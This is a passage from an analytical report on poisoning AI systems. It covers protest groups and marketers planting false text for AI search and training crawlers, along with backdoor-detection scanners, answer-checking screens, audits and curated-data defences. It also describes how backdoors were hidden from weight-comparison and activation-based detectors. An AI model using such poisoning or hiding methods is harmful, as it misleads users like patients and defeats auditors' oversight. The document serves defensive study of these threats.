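
Protesters use much the same methods with a different aim. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai, which some reports call r/poison, post absurd news in the hope that AI companies will collect it. In one headline, American regulators had ruled that vanilla soy lattes were legally three-bean soup. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

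Its best-known success came in June. Members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after a bite from his vice president, JD Vance, and a site called WKNA49 published the story as news. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, Search Assist, then told users that Trump was dead. It cited WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and fixed the answer.

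The false story in DuckDuckGo's answer almost certainly came from search, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" it, which suggests training. The incident database dates the answer to 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death, and the answer linked to its sources.

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, targets training data. It asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to pages of corrupted text, probably computer code with hard-to-spot errors, according to Red Hot Cyber. Five people are involved, and some reportedly work for major AI companies.

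They were encouraged by the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but they want to make models worse in general, which that experiment didn't test. Developers can also catch some faulty code by running it. In atomic128's forum thread about the project, *Poison Fountain*, one commenter objected that people who predict AI models will decay on bad data are assuming that the researchers who build them will do nothing about it.

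Artists have a more defensive tool called Nightshade, which alters a picture in ways people barely notice but makes it harder for an AI system to learn from. Artists who use it change only their own work and give human readers no false information. Nightshade also has little bearing on what a medical AI assistant writes about a drug.

The protesters' reasons vary. Many artists and authors object to companies training models on their work without permission. Poison Fountain's supporters worry about where AI development is heading and want to undermine it. The Reddit group also wants to expose how readily AI systems present nonsense as fact, as *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (Tom's Guide) describes.

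The main objection to planting such text is that it harms people who rely on AI answers. Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai because it considers the posts satire, and people who read them there can see that. Someone who asks a search engine whether the president is dead gets only the claim. The posts about Trump and rabies are unlikely to harm anyone, but a joke about a drug could do real damage once a summary has removed its context.

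Poisoned text spread across the web may also miss the companies it targets. The largest developers can best afford to filter their data, whereas TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that AI systems in hospitals, banks and government often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. Exposing the weakness is a better reason to plant text than damaging the models, but it doesn't need a permanent campaign, since Germain did it by planting one harmless claim and then publicly revealing the test.

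### Do the effects last?

The hot-dog and rabies answers both disappeared after reporters wrote about them. Publicity seems to have ended them, so a claim nobody exposes could last much longer. A seller can also keep publishing, as the road-bike campaign did for more than two years.

Nobody knows whether any of this text has changed a model's weights. In these cases, nobody tested this by asking the same question with search switched off. Poison Fountain is intended to affect trained models, but has not yet been shown to do so.

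### Who has a reason to target a specialised system?

Sellers of loosely regulated health products have the clearest motive, and some are already trying to influence general assistants. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that companies flooded r/biohackers, a Reddit group about supplements and experimental drugs, with disguised advertising that they wanted chatbots to pick up. The moderators responded by banning new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy.

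404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a Reddit thread in which a user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a peptide-dosing app. Once others had replied, the user added a link to the app. A moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots to comment on it.

In the network that Tang and colleagues describe, health products made up 17 per cent of the articles promoting lesser-known clients, and financial services 14 per cent. A securities promoter who owns a cheap, little-traded share could profit even from a very brief effect, because an investment assistant would need to repeat good news about the share only until the promoter had sold it.

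Planted text may work less well for financial products than for everyday services. In Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's simulations, agents that had retrieved planted text about an invented cryptocurrency mentioned the cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent of their reports. For an invented roadside-assistance service, the figure was 45 to 100 per cent. Each figure is based on only a handful of questions.

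A prescription drug company would gain a lot from a slanted clinical assistant, since one changed answer could affect many prescriptions, but it also has more to lose than a peptide seller if regulators find out. A company that took this risk would probably do better with a flattering journal paper than with Reddit posts, because a curated medical library is more likely to include the paper. It might also plant a false safety warning about a competitor's drug. Digiday reports that marketers already fear rivals will "poison" chatbots' answers about their brands.

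A litigant could publish commentary that misstates a precedent, hoping that a legal research tool will pass it on to the other side or the court. This would usually help in only one case, and a lawyer who reads the precedent would find the error.

None of these actors is publicly known to have planted text specifically to mislead a specialised system. This is weak reassurance, because a hospital or bank might not notice such an attack or might not disclose it. The articles that GEO vendors already publish can also reach a doctor or financial adviser who asks a professional question using a general assistant with live search.

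## Can poisoned knowledge be detected?

Defenders can detect some poisoned knowledge, mostly when they already know roughly what to look for. A hospital can inspect the text that goes into a system, the trained model, or the answers that come out. Text filters miss falsehoods written in ordinary prose, and most model scanners look for hidden triggers, though a false drug claim can do harm without one. Checking answers against established medical facts catches most harmful ones but also flags many harmless ones.

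### Why filters miss fluent falsehoods

The comments planted by Graf and colleagues showed that quality filters score how a whole document is written and don't check its claims. A fluent but false article about a drug can therefore score as well as a true one.

Catching a false claim requires checking the claim itself. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls it impractical and far too expensive for experts to screen all of an LLM's training data. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so researchers have tried automatic checks on them, including filters for unusual words and language models that judge each example.

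These checks work on crude poison. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge both caught much of the poison in a standard backdoor dataset. They failed against the paper's own attack, which made GPT-4.1 models mention a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, more often. Both checks flagged clean examples about as often as poisoned ones. Neither telling the judge about the attack nor paraphrasing the data made much difference.

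*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar failure. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples, designed to make the finished model leak private training data, into 5,040 clean ones about mathematics. They set anomaly detectors to flag the most unusual 2 per cent of examples and also tried a language-model judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, although flagging 2 per cent at random would have caught about two on average.

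Neither attack depended on false statements of fact, and the judge in the second study assessed relevance, safety and confidentiality, not truth. A judge prompted to check facts might do better on medical data. But it would be least reliable on obscure subjects, such as two rarely prescribed drugs, because its training data may contain little about them or include the same falsehood.

Filtering documents after retrieval may not help much either. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tested several such filters with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found only marginal benefits. Even a filter that used the correct labels for the poisoned documents made little difference, which suggests that many of the small model's errors had other causes.

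### Why an unknown trigger is hard to find

A tester would have to type a backdoor's trigger to see its planted behaviour. The small model in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take nearly 4,000 years. The tester might also not recognise the right phrase, because the planted behaviour can be as subtle as agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion.

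Detection is much easier if the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found patterns inside models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that distinguished prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Earlier methods did badly when the trigger was unknown. According to Khilar, gradient-based searches in a public competition recovered about 16 per cent of the triggers, roughly as many as randomly chosen sentences did.

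### What model scanners can find

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so when the scanner prompts a model with the special markers from its chat format, the model often produces fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner cuts this text into candidate phrases and ranks them by how strongly each one draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output more predictable. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because a partial or garbled version often activates the backdoor too.

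Khilar reports that this scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner also requires the model's files, so a hospital couldn't use it on a commercial chatbot. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorised poison in a backdoored model they had trained, so the leak may not be dependable.

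Khilar's own method finds triggers without running the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of the base model it came from and calculates how strongly the changes affect each token *t* in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly too, so the method also scores a few clean fine-tuned models and computes

*z*ₜ = (*s*ₜ − *μ*ₜ) / *σ*ₜ,

where *s*ₜ is the token's score in the suspect model, and *μ*ₜ and *σ*ₜ are the average and standard deviation of its scores in the clean ones. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked candidate was "ledger". The method picked out part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but the models had well under a billion parameters. When Khilar trained backdoored models to keep this score low, the method failed every time, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

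*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) includes a backdoor closer to memetic sabotage, which gave a model a negative view of one person. The researchers compared backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with the original, using several methods that each produce ranked lists of words describing what has changed. The best method put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers already knew which words to look for, and an auditor would have to spot them in the lists without knowing them in advance.

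They also found ways to hide the backdoors. Training a model to behave like the original on ordinary prompts hid the backdoor from detection methods that compare outputs or internal activity. Rearranging the model's internal units hid it from methods that compare weights. No single detection method worked against both.

Comparing a specialised model with its base model also misses false claims that the base model picked up from the web, because the comparison shows only what changed during fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues partly avoid this by allowing the reference model to come from a different family. They train the reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure where the two still differ. The difference tends to be largest on prompts at or near the trigger.

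They scored 518 groups of test prompts this way and checked whether the groups with the largest gaps were related to the hidden behaviour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten, the method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoors, compared with about 0.02 or less for random ordering. It also detected political censorship in a Chinese model. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain some.

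No scanner can rule out every backdoor. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. These proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly, so they matter more for models downloaded from strangers than for poison planted on the web.

None of these studies tested a scanner on a false medical fact. A model may process a false fact it has learned much like a true one, with no unusual internal pattern for a scanner to find. But a false belief is easier to test for than a backdoor, because anyone who asks about the drugs involved may see it.

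### Checking answers against a medical knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues designed a screen that checks a model's answers instead of looking for the poison. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that links drugs, diseases and symptoms by relations such as "may treat" or "may cause". Their graph, built automatically from PubMed papers, has 416,302 relations among 21,706 concepts. The screen works in four steps:

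1. GPT-4 reads the answer and extracts each medical claim as a triple, such as (*aspirin*, *may treat*, *headache*).
2. A smaller model trained on PubMed searches matches each part of the triple to the closest entry in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks for the matched triple in the graph. If the triple is there, the claim passes.
4. If the claim is a negative one, such as "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke", the program reverses the result, so the claim passes if the graph does *not* contain the positive version.

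The program treats claims that fail as potentially harmful. One failed claim is presumably enough to flag a whole passage, which would explain why the screen caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages but only 81.3 per cent of harmful triples.

NYU Langone says the screen works in near real time with any model and runs easily on consumer-grade hardware. But the tested version sent the text to OpenAI to extract the claims, so a hospital that keeps patient data in-house would need a local model for that step.

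### How often would the screen be wrong?

The 91.9 per cent figure is the screen's recall, the share of harmful passages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are harmful. A screen can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, so researchers often combine the two in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The screen's F1 was 85.7 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives the precision:

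precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80.

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. That seems acceptable, but it depends on how many of the test passages were harmful. Alber and colleagues also report an accuracy of 78.1 per cent, which makes it possible to work this out. If *h* is the harmful share, the screen missed 0.081*h* of all passages. With a precision of 80.3 per cent, its false alarms were 0.919*h* × (1/0.803 − 1), or about 0.225*h*. Together these errors make up the remaining 21.9 per cent:

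0.081*h* + 0.225*h* = 0.219, so *h* ≈ 0.71.

About 71 per cent of the test passages were harmful, and the screen flagged roughly 56 per cent of the harmless ones. Because so many passages were harmful, a program that flagged every passage would have had an F1 of 83 per cent, nearly as high as the screen's.

Harmful answers should be much rarer in a working hospital system. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 answers if the screen's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

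| Harmful answers per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 715 (as in the test) | 657 | 161 | 80% |
| 100 | 92 | 508 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 559 | 1.6% |
| 1 | about 1 | 564 | 0.2% |

If one answer in 100 were harmful, staff would have to check about 60 flagged answers to find each harmful one, and would probably soon start ignoring the flags.

The real false-alarm rate could be lower. The test passages probably came from the small models in the experiment, and a better model might write claims that are easier to match. Errors in extracting the claims also seem to raise the rate. The published figures imply that with manually extracted claims, the screen flagged only about 22 per cent of harmless passages. But if one answer in 100 were harmful, only about 4 per cent of the answers it flagged would be harmful.

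### What the graph cannot judge

The screen can confirm a statement only if the graph already contains it, so it would flag a true statement about a new treatment until somebody updated the graph. Alber and colleagues also tried a different graph, based on a large American medical vocabulary, and found that it contained only about 11 per cent of the true relationships they tested.

A triple also cannot express degree. "Drug A may treat disease B" is the same triple whether the drug helps most patients or one in 50, and whether the answer gives the right dose or ten times too much. The triple omits conditions such as the patient's age or kidney function.

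The screen is particularly weak at checking negative claims. Suppose a poisoned model writes that two rarely prescribed drugs do not interact, when in fact they do. The program looks for an interaction between them in the graph, and if the graph's makers missed it, the false claim passes. This is most likely to happen on obscure subjects, where there is also the least other text to counter planted text.

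Attackers can also target the graph itself. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether an attacker could use a language model to corrupt graphs built from medical papers. If so, a fraudulent paper could mislead both the medical model and the screen meant to correct it.

### Can a bad answer be traced to its source?

When an answer is wrong, staff need to find the text responsible so they can remove it. This is feasible in a retrieval system if the software logs which documents it gave the model for each answer. The answer's citations are less reliable, because a model can use one document and cite another.

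Staff can then test the answer with and without each document *d*, as with a campaign's pages, and measure

effect of *d* = P(false answer | all documents) − P(false answer | all documents except *d*).

If several documents make the same claim, staff would have to remove them in groups. Five retrieved documents have only 32 possible combinations, so a program could try them all.

Tracing a false claim to a model's training text is much harder. The direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect document, but this is far too expensive to repeat for every candidate. Researchers can instead estimate the result with influence functions, which use the model's gradients to calculate how much a training example made an answer more likely. This method requires the training data and a lot of computing power, and many similar documents may each have had only a small effect.

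A text search takes fewer resources if the training data is public, but it finds documents that contain the claim, whether or not the model learned it from them. Microsoft's scanner can recover fragments of poisoned examples without the training data. But these fragments, like the passages in DFRLab's completion test, don't show which page they came from.

### A standing audit

A hospital can't inspect every output its system might produce, but it can regularly test the claims that would do the most harm if wrong. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that health systems test for planted misinformation and compare outputs with medical knowledge bases. A standing audit repeats the same questions after every update and compares the answers with earlier ones.

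The hospital's pharmacists and doctors might write 200 questions about likely targets, such as heavily marketed supplements, recently changed guidelines and interactions between rarely prescribed drugs. They would record the correct answer to each, with its source and date, and write several versions of each question, including some in a patient's words. They should keep the questions private so that nobody can tune a system to answer them correctly.

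The audit needs to ask each question many times, because a model's answers vary. If a system gives the false answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model gives a false answer one time in ten, asking the question 30 times gives a 96 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once. An audit of 200 questions, each asked 30 times, would produce 6,000 answers. Software could compare these with the previous version's answers, so that staff read only those whose meaning had changed. Some changes will be correct, for instance after a new guideline, so the audit should also save the documents the model used for each answer.

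*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) shows why the audit should be repeated after every update. The researchers continued training models on plausible misinformation and compared successive versions. When 50 per cent or more of the data was poisoned, over 55 per cent of responses switched from the correct fact to the false one, yet overall performance did not fall. The switches were abrupt, so a model could pass one audit and fail the next. An outsider could hardly poison at least half of a whole training set, but might do so for a subject with few documents.

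"Update" here includes new models and changes to the document store or search service. An assistant with live search also needs checking on a schedule, perhaps every night, because the web changes between the hospital's updates.

Comparing versions reveals only changes, so an error that was there from the start will show up only in a comparison with the experts' recorded answers. The audit will also miss false claims that its questions don't cover and backdoors whose triggers they don't contain. Adding a random sample of recent questions from staff would widen its coverage, but an expert would have to check those answers without an earlier version for comparison.

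## What does cutting a specialised system off from the open web achieve?

Cutting a specialised system off from the open web blocks the easiest attacks, because a saboteur can no longer reach the system by posting a comment or setting up a website. However, isolation doesn't remove what the base model already learned from the web or make the remaining sources accurate. The system also covers less and goes out of date sooner.

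Insulation can mean anything from restricting the training data to having an expert read every new document. Official advice on most of these measures comes from NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the three US agencies wrote with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. (The NSA is the US electronic intelligence agency, and CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.)

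### Training only on chosen texts

The agencies advise developers to use only authoritative sources as far as they can. Training a medical model from scratch on only journals, textbooks and guidelines would keep the saboteur's web pages out of its training data, but false claims in the literature, such as those about bixonimania, could still get in.

The main drawback is that there may not be enough text to train on. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 140 billion tokens. A 500-page textbook contains perhaps 300,000 tokens, so the developer would need the equivalent of about 470,000 textbooks.

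A small collection can also give each false document more weight. Suppose the web has *g* genuine and *m* planted documents on a subject, and curators accept a fraction *q* of the genuine ones and *p* of the planted ones. The ratio of planted to genuine documents in the collection is then

(*p* × *m*) / (*q* × *g*).

The share of planted documents is lower in the curated collection than on the web only if curators accept a smaller fraction of the planted documents (*p*) than of the genuine ones (*q*). Suppose 20 of the 200 web documents about a pair of drugs are planted, or 10 per cent. If curators accept 18 genuine documents and one planted one, the planted share falls to about 5 per cent. If stricter curators accept only four genuine documents and the same planted one, it rises to 20 per cent.

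On the other hand, a pharmacist can read five documents in an afternoon but could never read the whole web, so a small collection is safer if somebody checks it properly.

### Lists of approved sources

A list of approved sources for retrieval is cheaper than a new training set, because staff can change it without retraining the model. The software searches only the journals, regulators and medical societies on the list, so a blog post about hot dogs or a Reddit thread can't come up.

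With such a list, staff approve publishers rather than individual claims. *Cureus* published the article that cited bixonimania, and in August 2026 it also published *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a sensible discussion of how hospitals should manage these tools. Staff who approve sources by journal have to admit both articles or neither, unless they also block individual papers.

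Curators also have to recognise fakes. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, the Russian company behind the planned German copy of Wikipedia. The documents describe plans for reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks in several languages. At least three Wikipedia-style sites intended for Armenia went online before the hosting company blocked them. A curator who approved sources because they looked like encyclopedias or research institutes could let such sites in. It is safer to list exact web addresses and confirm each one with the organisation that supposedly runs it.

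A closed list also leaves some questions unanswered, because removing a bad source doesn't fill the kind of data void that *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes. To stop the model from answering these questions from its weights, the operator can set the software to withhold any answer that no retrieved passage supports, and test that setting with questions the library can't answer.

### Frozen, delayed and random snapshots

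Developers can avoid a known campaign by using a copy of the web from before it began. For example, a developer who used nothing collected after November 2024 would avoid almost all of Common Crawl's pages from the Pravda network's English-language site. Developers can't choose a cutoff date this way for a campaign they haven't discovered, because they don't know when it began.

An old snapshot also preserves old errors. One from January 2024 would predate bixonimania, but it would include the 2023 paper on acne and insulin resistance without its 2026 retraction. It would also lack any drug approvals or withdrawals since then. Staff can partly solve this in a document store by removing papers as journals retract them and adding new guidelines one at a time, while blocking all other additions. A trained model would need more training for each of these changes.

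A delay gives people time to find a planted text before anyone collects it. Even a day's wait helps with Wikipedia, because many volunteers check recent edits. Scientific papers get much less scrutiny after publication. The four withdrawn papers on skin and eye conditions all stayed up for more than a year, so a hospital that held new papers back for a month would still have let all four into its system.

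NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that sites like Wikipedia randomise the order in which they copy their articles. An attacker who knows when an article will be copied needs only one well-timed edit. If the copy could be made at any time in 24 hours, a false edit that stays up for 30 minutes has about a 2 per cent chance (30 in 1,440) of being copied. The attacker can try again, but repeated vandalism attracts attention. The agencies acknowledge that delays and random timing both rely on curators who can spot malicious edits, and that subtle ones may look valid to a human reviewer.

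### What hashes and signatures can prove

A file's cryptographic hash changes completely if a single letter of the file changes, so a hospital that records a guideline's hash when it approves the guideline can detect any later alteration. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The publisher creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

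The agencies recommend a signed record of where data came from and how they changed, to which people can add entries but not alter old ones. One common way to build such a record is to compute each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *entry*ₙ).

If an employee secretly rewrote entry 40, its hash would change, and so would the hash of every later entry. The agencies also say that whoever revises a document should sign the revision, and that developers should abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

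None of this shows whether a document is true. The bixonimania preprints would have passed, because the files came from a real preprint server and nobody had tampered with them. The record is more useful after someone discovers a problem. When a journal retracts a paper, the hospital can look up when the paper entered its library and which versions of the model were trained on it.

Hashes also work poorly for ordinary web pages, which often change for legitimate reasons and have no approved original to compare them with. For crawled data, the agencies suggest trusting information only if it appears on many websites. That would stop a single blog post, but the Pravda network carries the same stories on hundreds of sites, so a developer would have to count independent publishers rather than websites.

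### Treating comments separately

Graf and colleagues suggest that the software used to extract text from web pages should recognise user comments and either remove them or filter them separately. This would block the route they simulated, but it would also discard useful comments, including those that correct a mistake in the article.

Their second suggestion is to flag pages that let people post without an account, or to give those pages less weight in training. By their counts, this would affect only about 0.8 per cent of the crawl.

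They also propose comparing successive crawls of the same page and treating new user-written text as riskier. Most new comments are harmless, though, and a patient attacker could post early and wait. Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and looking for repetitive comments. A change to WordPress, which runs many of the pages with comments, would protect a lot of sites at once.

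Graf and colleagues present these as untested suggestions. None of them would stop a saboteur who publishes whole pages. Most are also measures for whoever trains the base model, and a hospital that downloads a finished model can't apply those afterwards.

### Reading every addition

An expert who reads each new document can catch a false claim that all the automatic measures miss. If a hospital adds 40 documents a week and each takes half an hour to read, it needs 20 hours of an expert's time every week. The expert has to compare the claims with other evidence, because a document that is wrong can still look sound, as the *Cureus* article presumably did to its peer reviewers.

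A check by a second person also protects against dishonest or careless staff. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has warned companies that one fabricated file in an internal document base can affect an AI system's later answers, according to the Ukrainian news site PSM.

### Closed libraries for doctors and courts

A medical assistant that answers only from licensed journals and guidelines combines several of these measures. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications* accepts that retrieval from approved sources may help, but argues that hospitals must test whether the search finds the right passages, whether the sources are current, and whether the citations support the answer.

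Independent evidence on how well such assistants work is limited. According to the same article, much of the research on clinical language models comes from single hospitals, relies on indirect measures such as user satisfaction, or is funded by the company selling the product. Companies also update their products without disclosing what changed, so a good result may not apply to a later version. The article recommends keeping transcripts and recording the date of each test. A closed library also doesn't protect patients who ask a general chatbot at home, and much of the medical use of language models happens this way.

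In *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced small models that would help courts draft decisions. (Diia is the government's app for public services.) A Polish company, Beyond.pl, will supply the computing power, which the ministry says will let it train models without the risk of data leaking. That kind of isolation protects confidential documents but doesn't stop false ones from entering the system. If a court's system reads case files, it will read documents written by people who want to win, even if it has no connection to the internet. It would need to record which party supplied each document and keep the parties' claims separate from established law.

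### Ukraine's Siaivo

Ukraine is applying some of these measures on a national scale with Siaivo ("radiance"), a language model for public services, education and business. The ministry has described it as one way to depend less on outside information, because its developers train it on verified Ukrainian data. Digital State UA's government account *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* reports that the mobile operator Kyivstar is paying for the model and leading its development, and will hand it over to the state.

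The project collects and checks texts from about 90 public bodies, research institutions, media organisations and universities, according to РБК-Україна's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"*. The state archives alone have provided over 10 terabytes. In *Be part of the history of Ukrainian artificial intelligence* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation also invited businesses and cultural organisations to contribute, so the collection isn't entirely closed.

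Despite the emphasis on verified data, the developers are building Siaivo by adapting Gemma, a family of open models that Google pretrained on large amounts of web text and other data. Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025) describes a plan to start training on Google's computers and then move entirely to local ones. That would give Ukraine control over the machines, but it wouldn't remove anything Gemma had already learned.

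It isn't even clear which Gemma model Siaivo is built on. Економічна правда's *Розробку національної LLM "Сяйво" планують завершити в листопаді цього року* (2026) reported in June that the team had switched from Gemma 3 to a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. But Мінфін's *Україна готує власний аналог ChatGPT* (2026), published in October, still names Gemma 3. Outsiders need to know which model it was to work out what Siaivo inherited.

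"Verified" can also mean only that a text has been transcribed correctly. In November, InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026) reported that the project was looking for volunteers without technical experience to compare automatically transcribed pages with the original scans and correct mistakes before the team's final check. This ensures that the model learns what a document says, but it doesn't test whether the document is true, and Ukraine's archives presumably contain many official Soviet documents that are authentic but false.

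Even this limited check is a lot of work. If a scanned page takes up a megabyte, 10 terabytes holds ten million pages. Comparing them all with the scans, at a minute per page, would take about 170,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people.

The project has tested Siaivo only in private so far. Главком's *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель* (2026) reported a closed trial in June, and the developers plan to open the model to the public in January 2027. Over 70 specialists assess it in committees on science and technology, law, history and culture, and language, and their criteria include resistance to disinformation. Мінфін cautions that a Ukrainian dataset doesn't by itself guarantee correct answers.

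Once Siaivo is public, outsiders could ask it and the unmodified Gemma the same questions about false claims from Russian campaigns, with search switched off. If Siaivo repeated fewer of the claims, the Ukrainian training would be the likely reason. The test should include some claims that the Ukrainian texts don't mention, because those answers would show how much of Gemma's web knowledge remains in Siaivo.

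Siaivo is also more than a year late. Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* reports that the first version was due by December 2025, and then in late spring 2026. Collecting and digitising texts takes time, but insulation doesn't explain all of the delay. The team chose to practise by training a trial model with 4 billion parameters before paying for the large one.

The developers plan to publish part of the dataset with the model, so researchers could search that part for false claims, as they can with FineWeb. Graf and colleagues note that attackers can study open data too, but nobody has measured how much this helps them. They also argue that planted text can more easily saturate the web in a language with fewer pages, which is a good reason for a country like Ukraine to collect its own texts.

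### Who chooses the sources?

Whoever chooses a system's sources can slant it more thoroughly than an outsider could. *Terminator pravoslavnic*, a review of the pro-Kremlin press by the Romanian fact-checking site Veridica, reports that Vladimir Putin wants Russian AI trained on "traditional values". Every document in a collection chosen for that purpose could be authentic, signed and approved by an expert, so the safeguards described so far would protect the slant from correction.

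Curators can also share a bias without any political pressure. If all the reviewers trained in the same hospital, they may all reject a treatment that doctors elsewhere use successfully. A wider range of reviewers helps, and so does publishing the selection rules and the reasons for rejecting sources. Siaivo partly does this through its committees and its plan to release data. But a government at war has an interest in the model's output about the war, and outsiders can check only the part of the dataset it releases.

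### Training from scratch or fine-tuning?

The strongest objection to insulating a fine-tuned model from the open web is that its base model was usually trained on it. Training from scratch avoids this problem but has other weaknesses. The table compares the two approaches, assuming the same experts choose the texts for both.

| | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned from a base model |
|---|---|---|
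| Web text behind the answers | None, if the collection excludes it | Whatever the base model learned and kept |
| Chosen text needed | Billions of tokens | Often a few thousand examples |
| A false document in the collection | Few other texts may contradict it | The base model may have learned better, but each example counts for more |
| Flaws planted by a supplier | None from a base model | Possible, including ones that fine-tuning activates |
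| Updating a fact | More training, or a new model | Another round of fine-tuning |

Training on the open web also gives a model some protection, because what it learns about a common drug such as aspirin helps counter a planted claim. A model trained only on a narrow collection would have less of this protection. The advantage may disappear for a claim about two rarely prescribed drugs.

Most hospitals can't afford to train a model from scratch. It is more realistic for them to take a base model from a supplier they have reason to trust, give it a small reviewed library, and test it on the most dangerous claims before and after fine-tuning. Staff can keep the library current without retraining the model by adding each new guideline the day they approve it.

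When a system's accuracy falls, the NSA, CISA and the FBI suggest looking at how quickly. A slow decline is more likely to mean that the facts have changed, and a sudden drop is more likely to mean that somebody is attacking the system. This is only a rough guide, because a campaign that adds a few pages a month could also cause a slow decline, and a major new guideline could change many correct answers overnight.

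### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The agencies' guidance is not legally binding. On 22 May 2025, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the guidance, whose intended readers include defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

The agencies' most relevant advice for an organisation that builds on somebody else's model is to ask the developer what data it used and to require a certificate that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. This certificate gives limited assurance, because a developer could honestly sign it for a model with poison that nobody has found. The agencies also accept that filtering web-scale data is a best-effort task and that they can't yet prescribe exact methods for it. For now, they advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled datasets not to use them.

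Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and some systems that assist judges, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers will have to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pretrained components (which the Act calls model poisoning). The article doesn't prescribe curated training data or lists of approved sources. It doesn't mention retrieval poisoning either, but it does cover inputs designed to make a model err, and a planted document might count as one.

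These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already subject to EU safety law. A general chatbot that a doctor happens to consult about a drug may not count as high-risk.

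## Can a system answer correctly when some of its sources are poisoned?

A system can answer correctly even when some of its sources are poisoned, if it consults many sources separately and the good ones outnumber the bad. Several methods based on this idea mathematically guarantee that the answer won't change unless an attacker plants more than a stated number of documents. That limit is usually small, often one document in ten, and a saboteur who owns a hundred websites can exceed it.

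### Splitting the training data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applied the idea to training. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every question. A planted document lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose 50 models vote on whether two drugs interact, and 34 say yes and 16 say no. At worst, each planted document turns a yes into a no, which cuts the lead by two. After eight planted documents the vote is 26 to 24, and the answer stands. After nine it is 25 to 25, and the answer stands only if the system breaks ties in its favour. In general, an answer with *n*₁ votes against *n*₂ for the runner-up withstands

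⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

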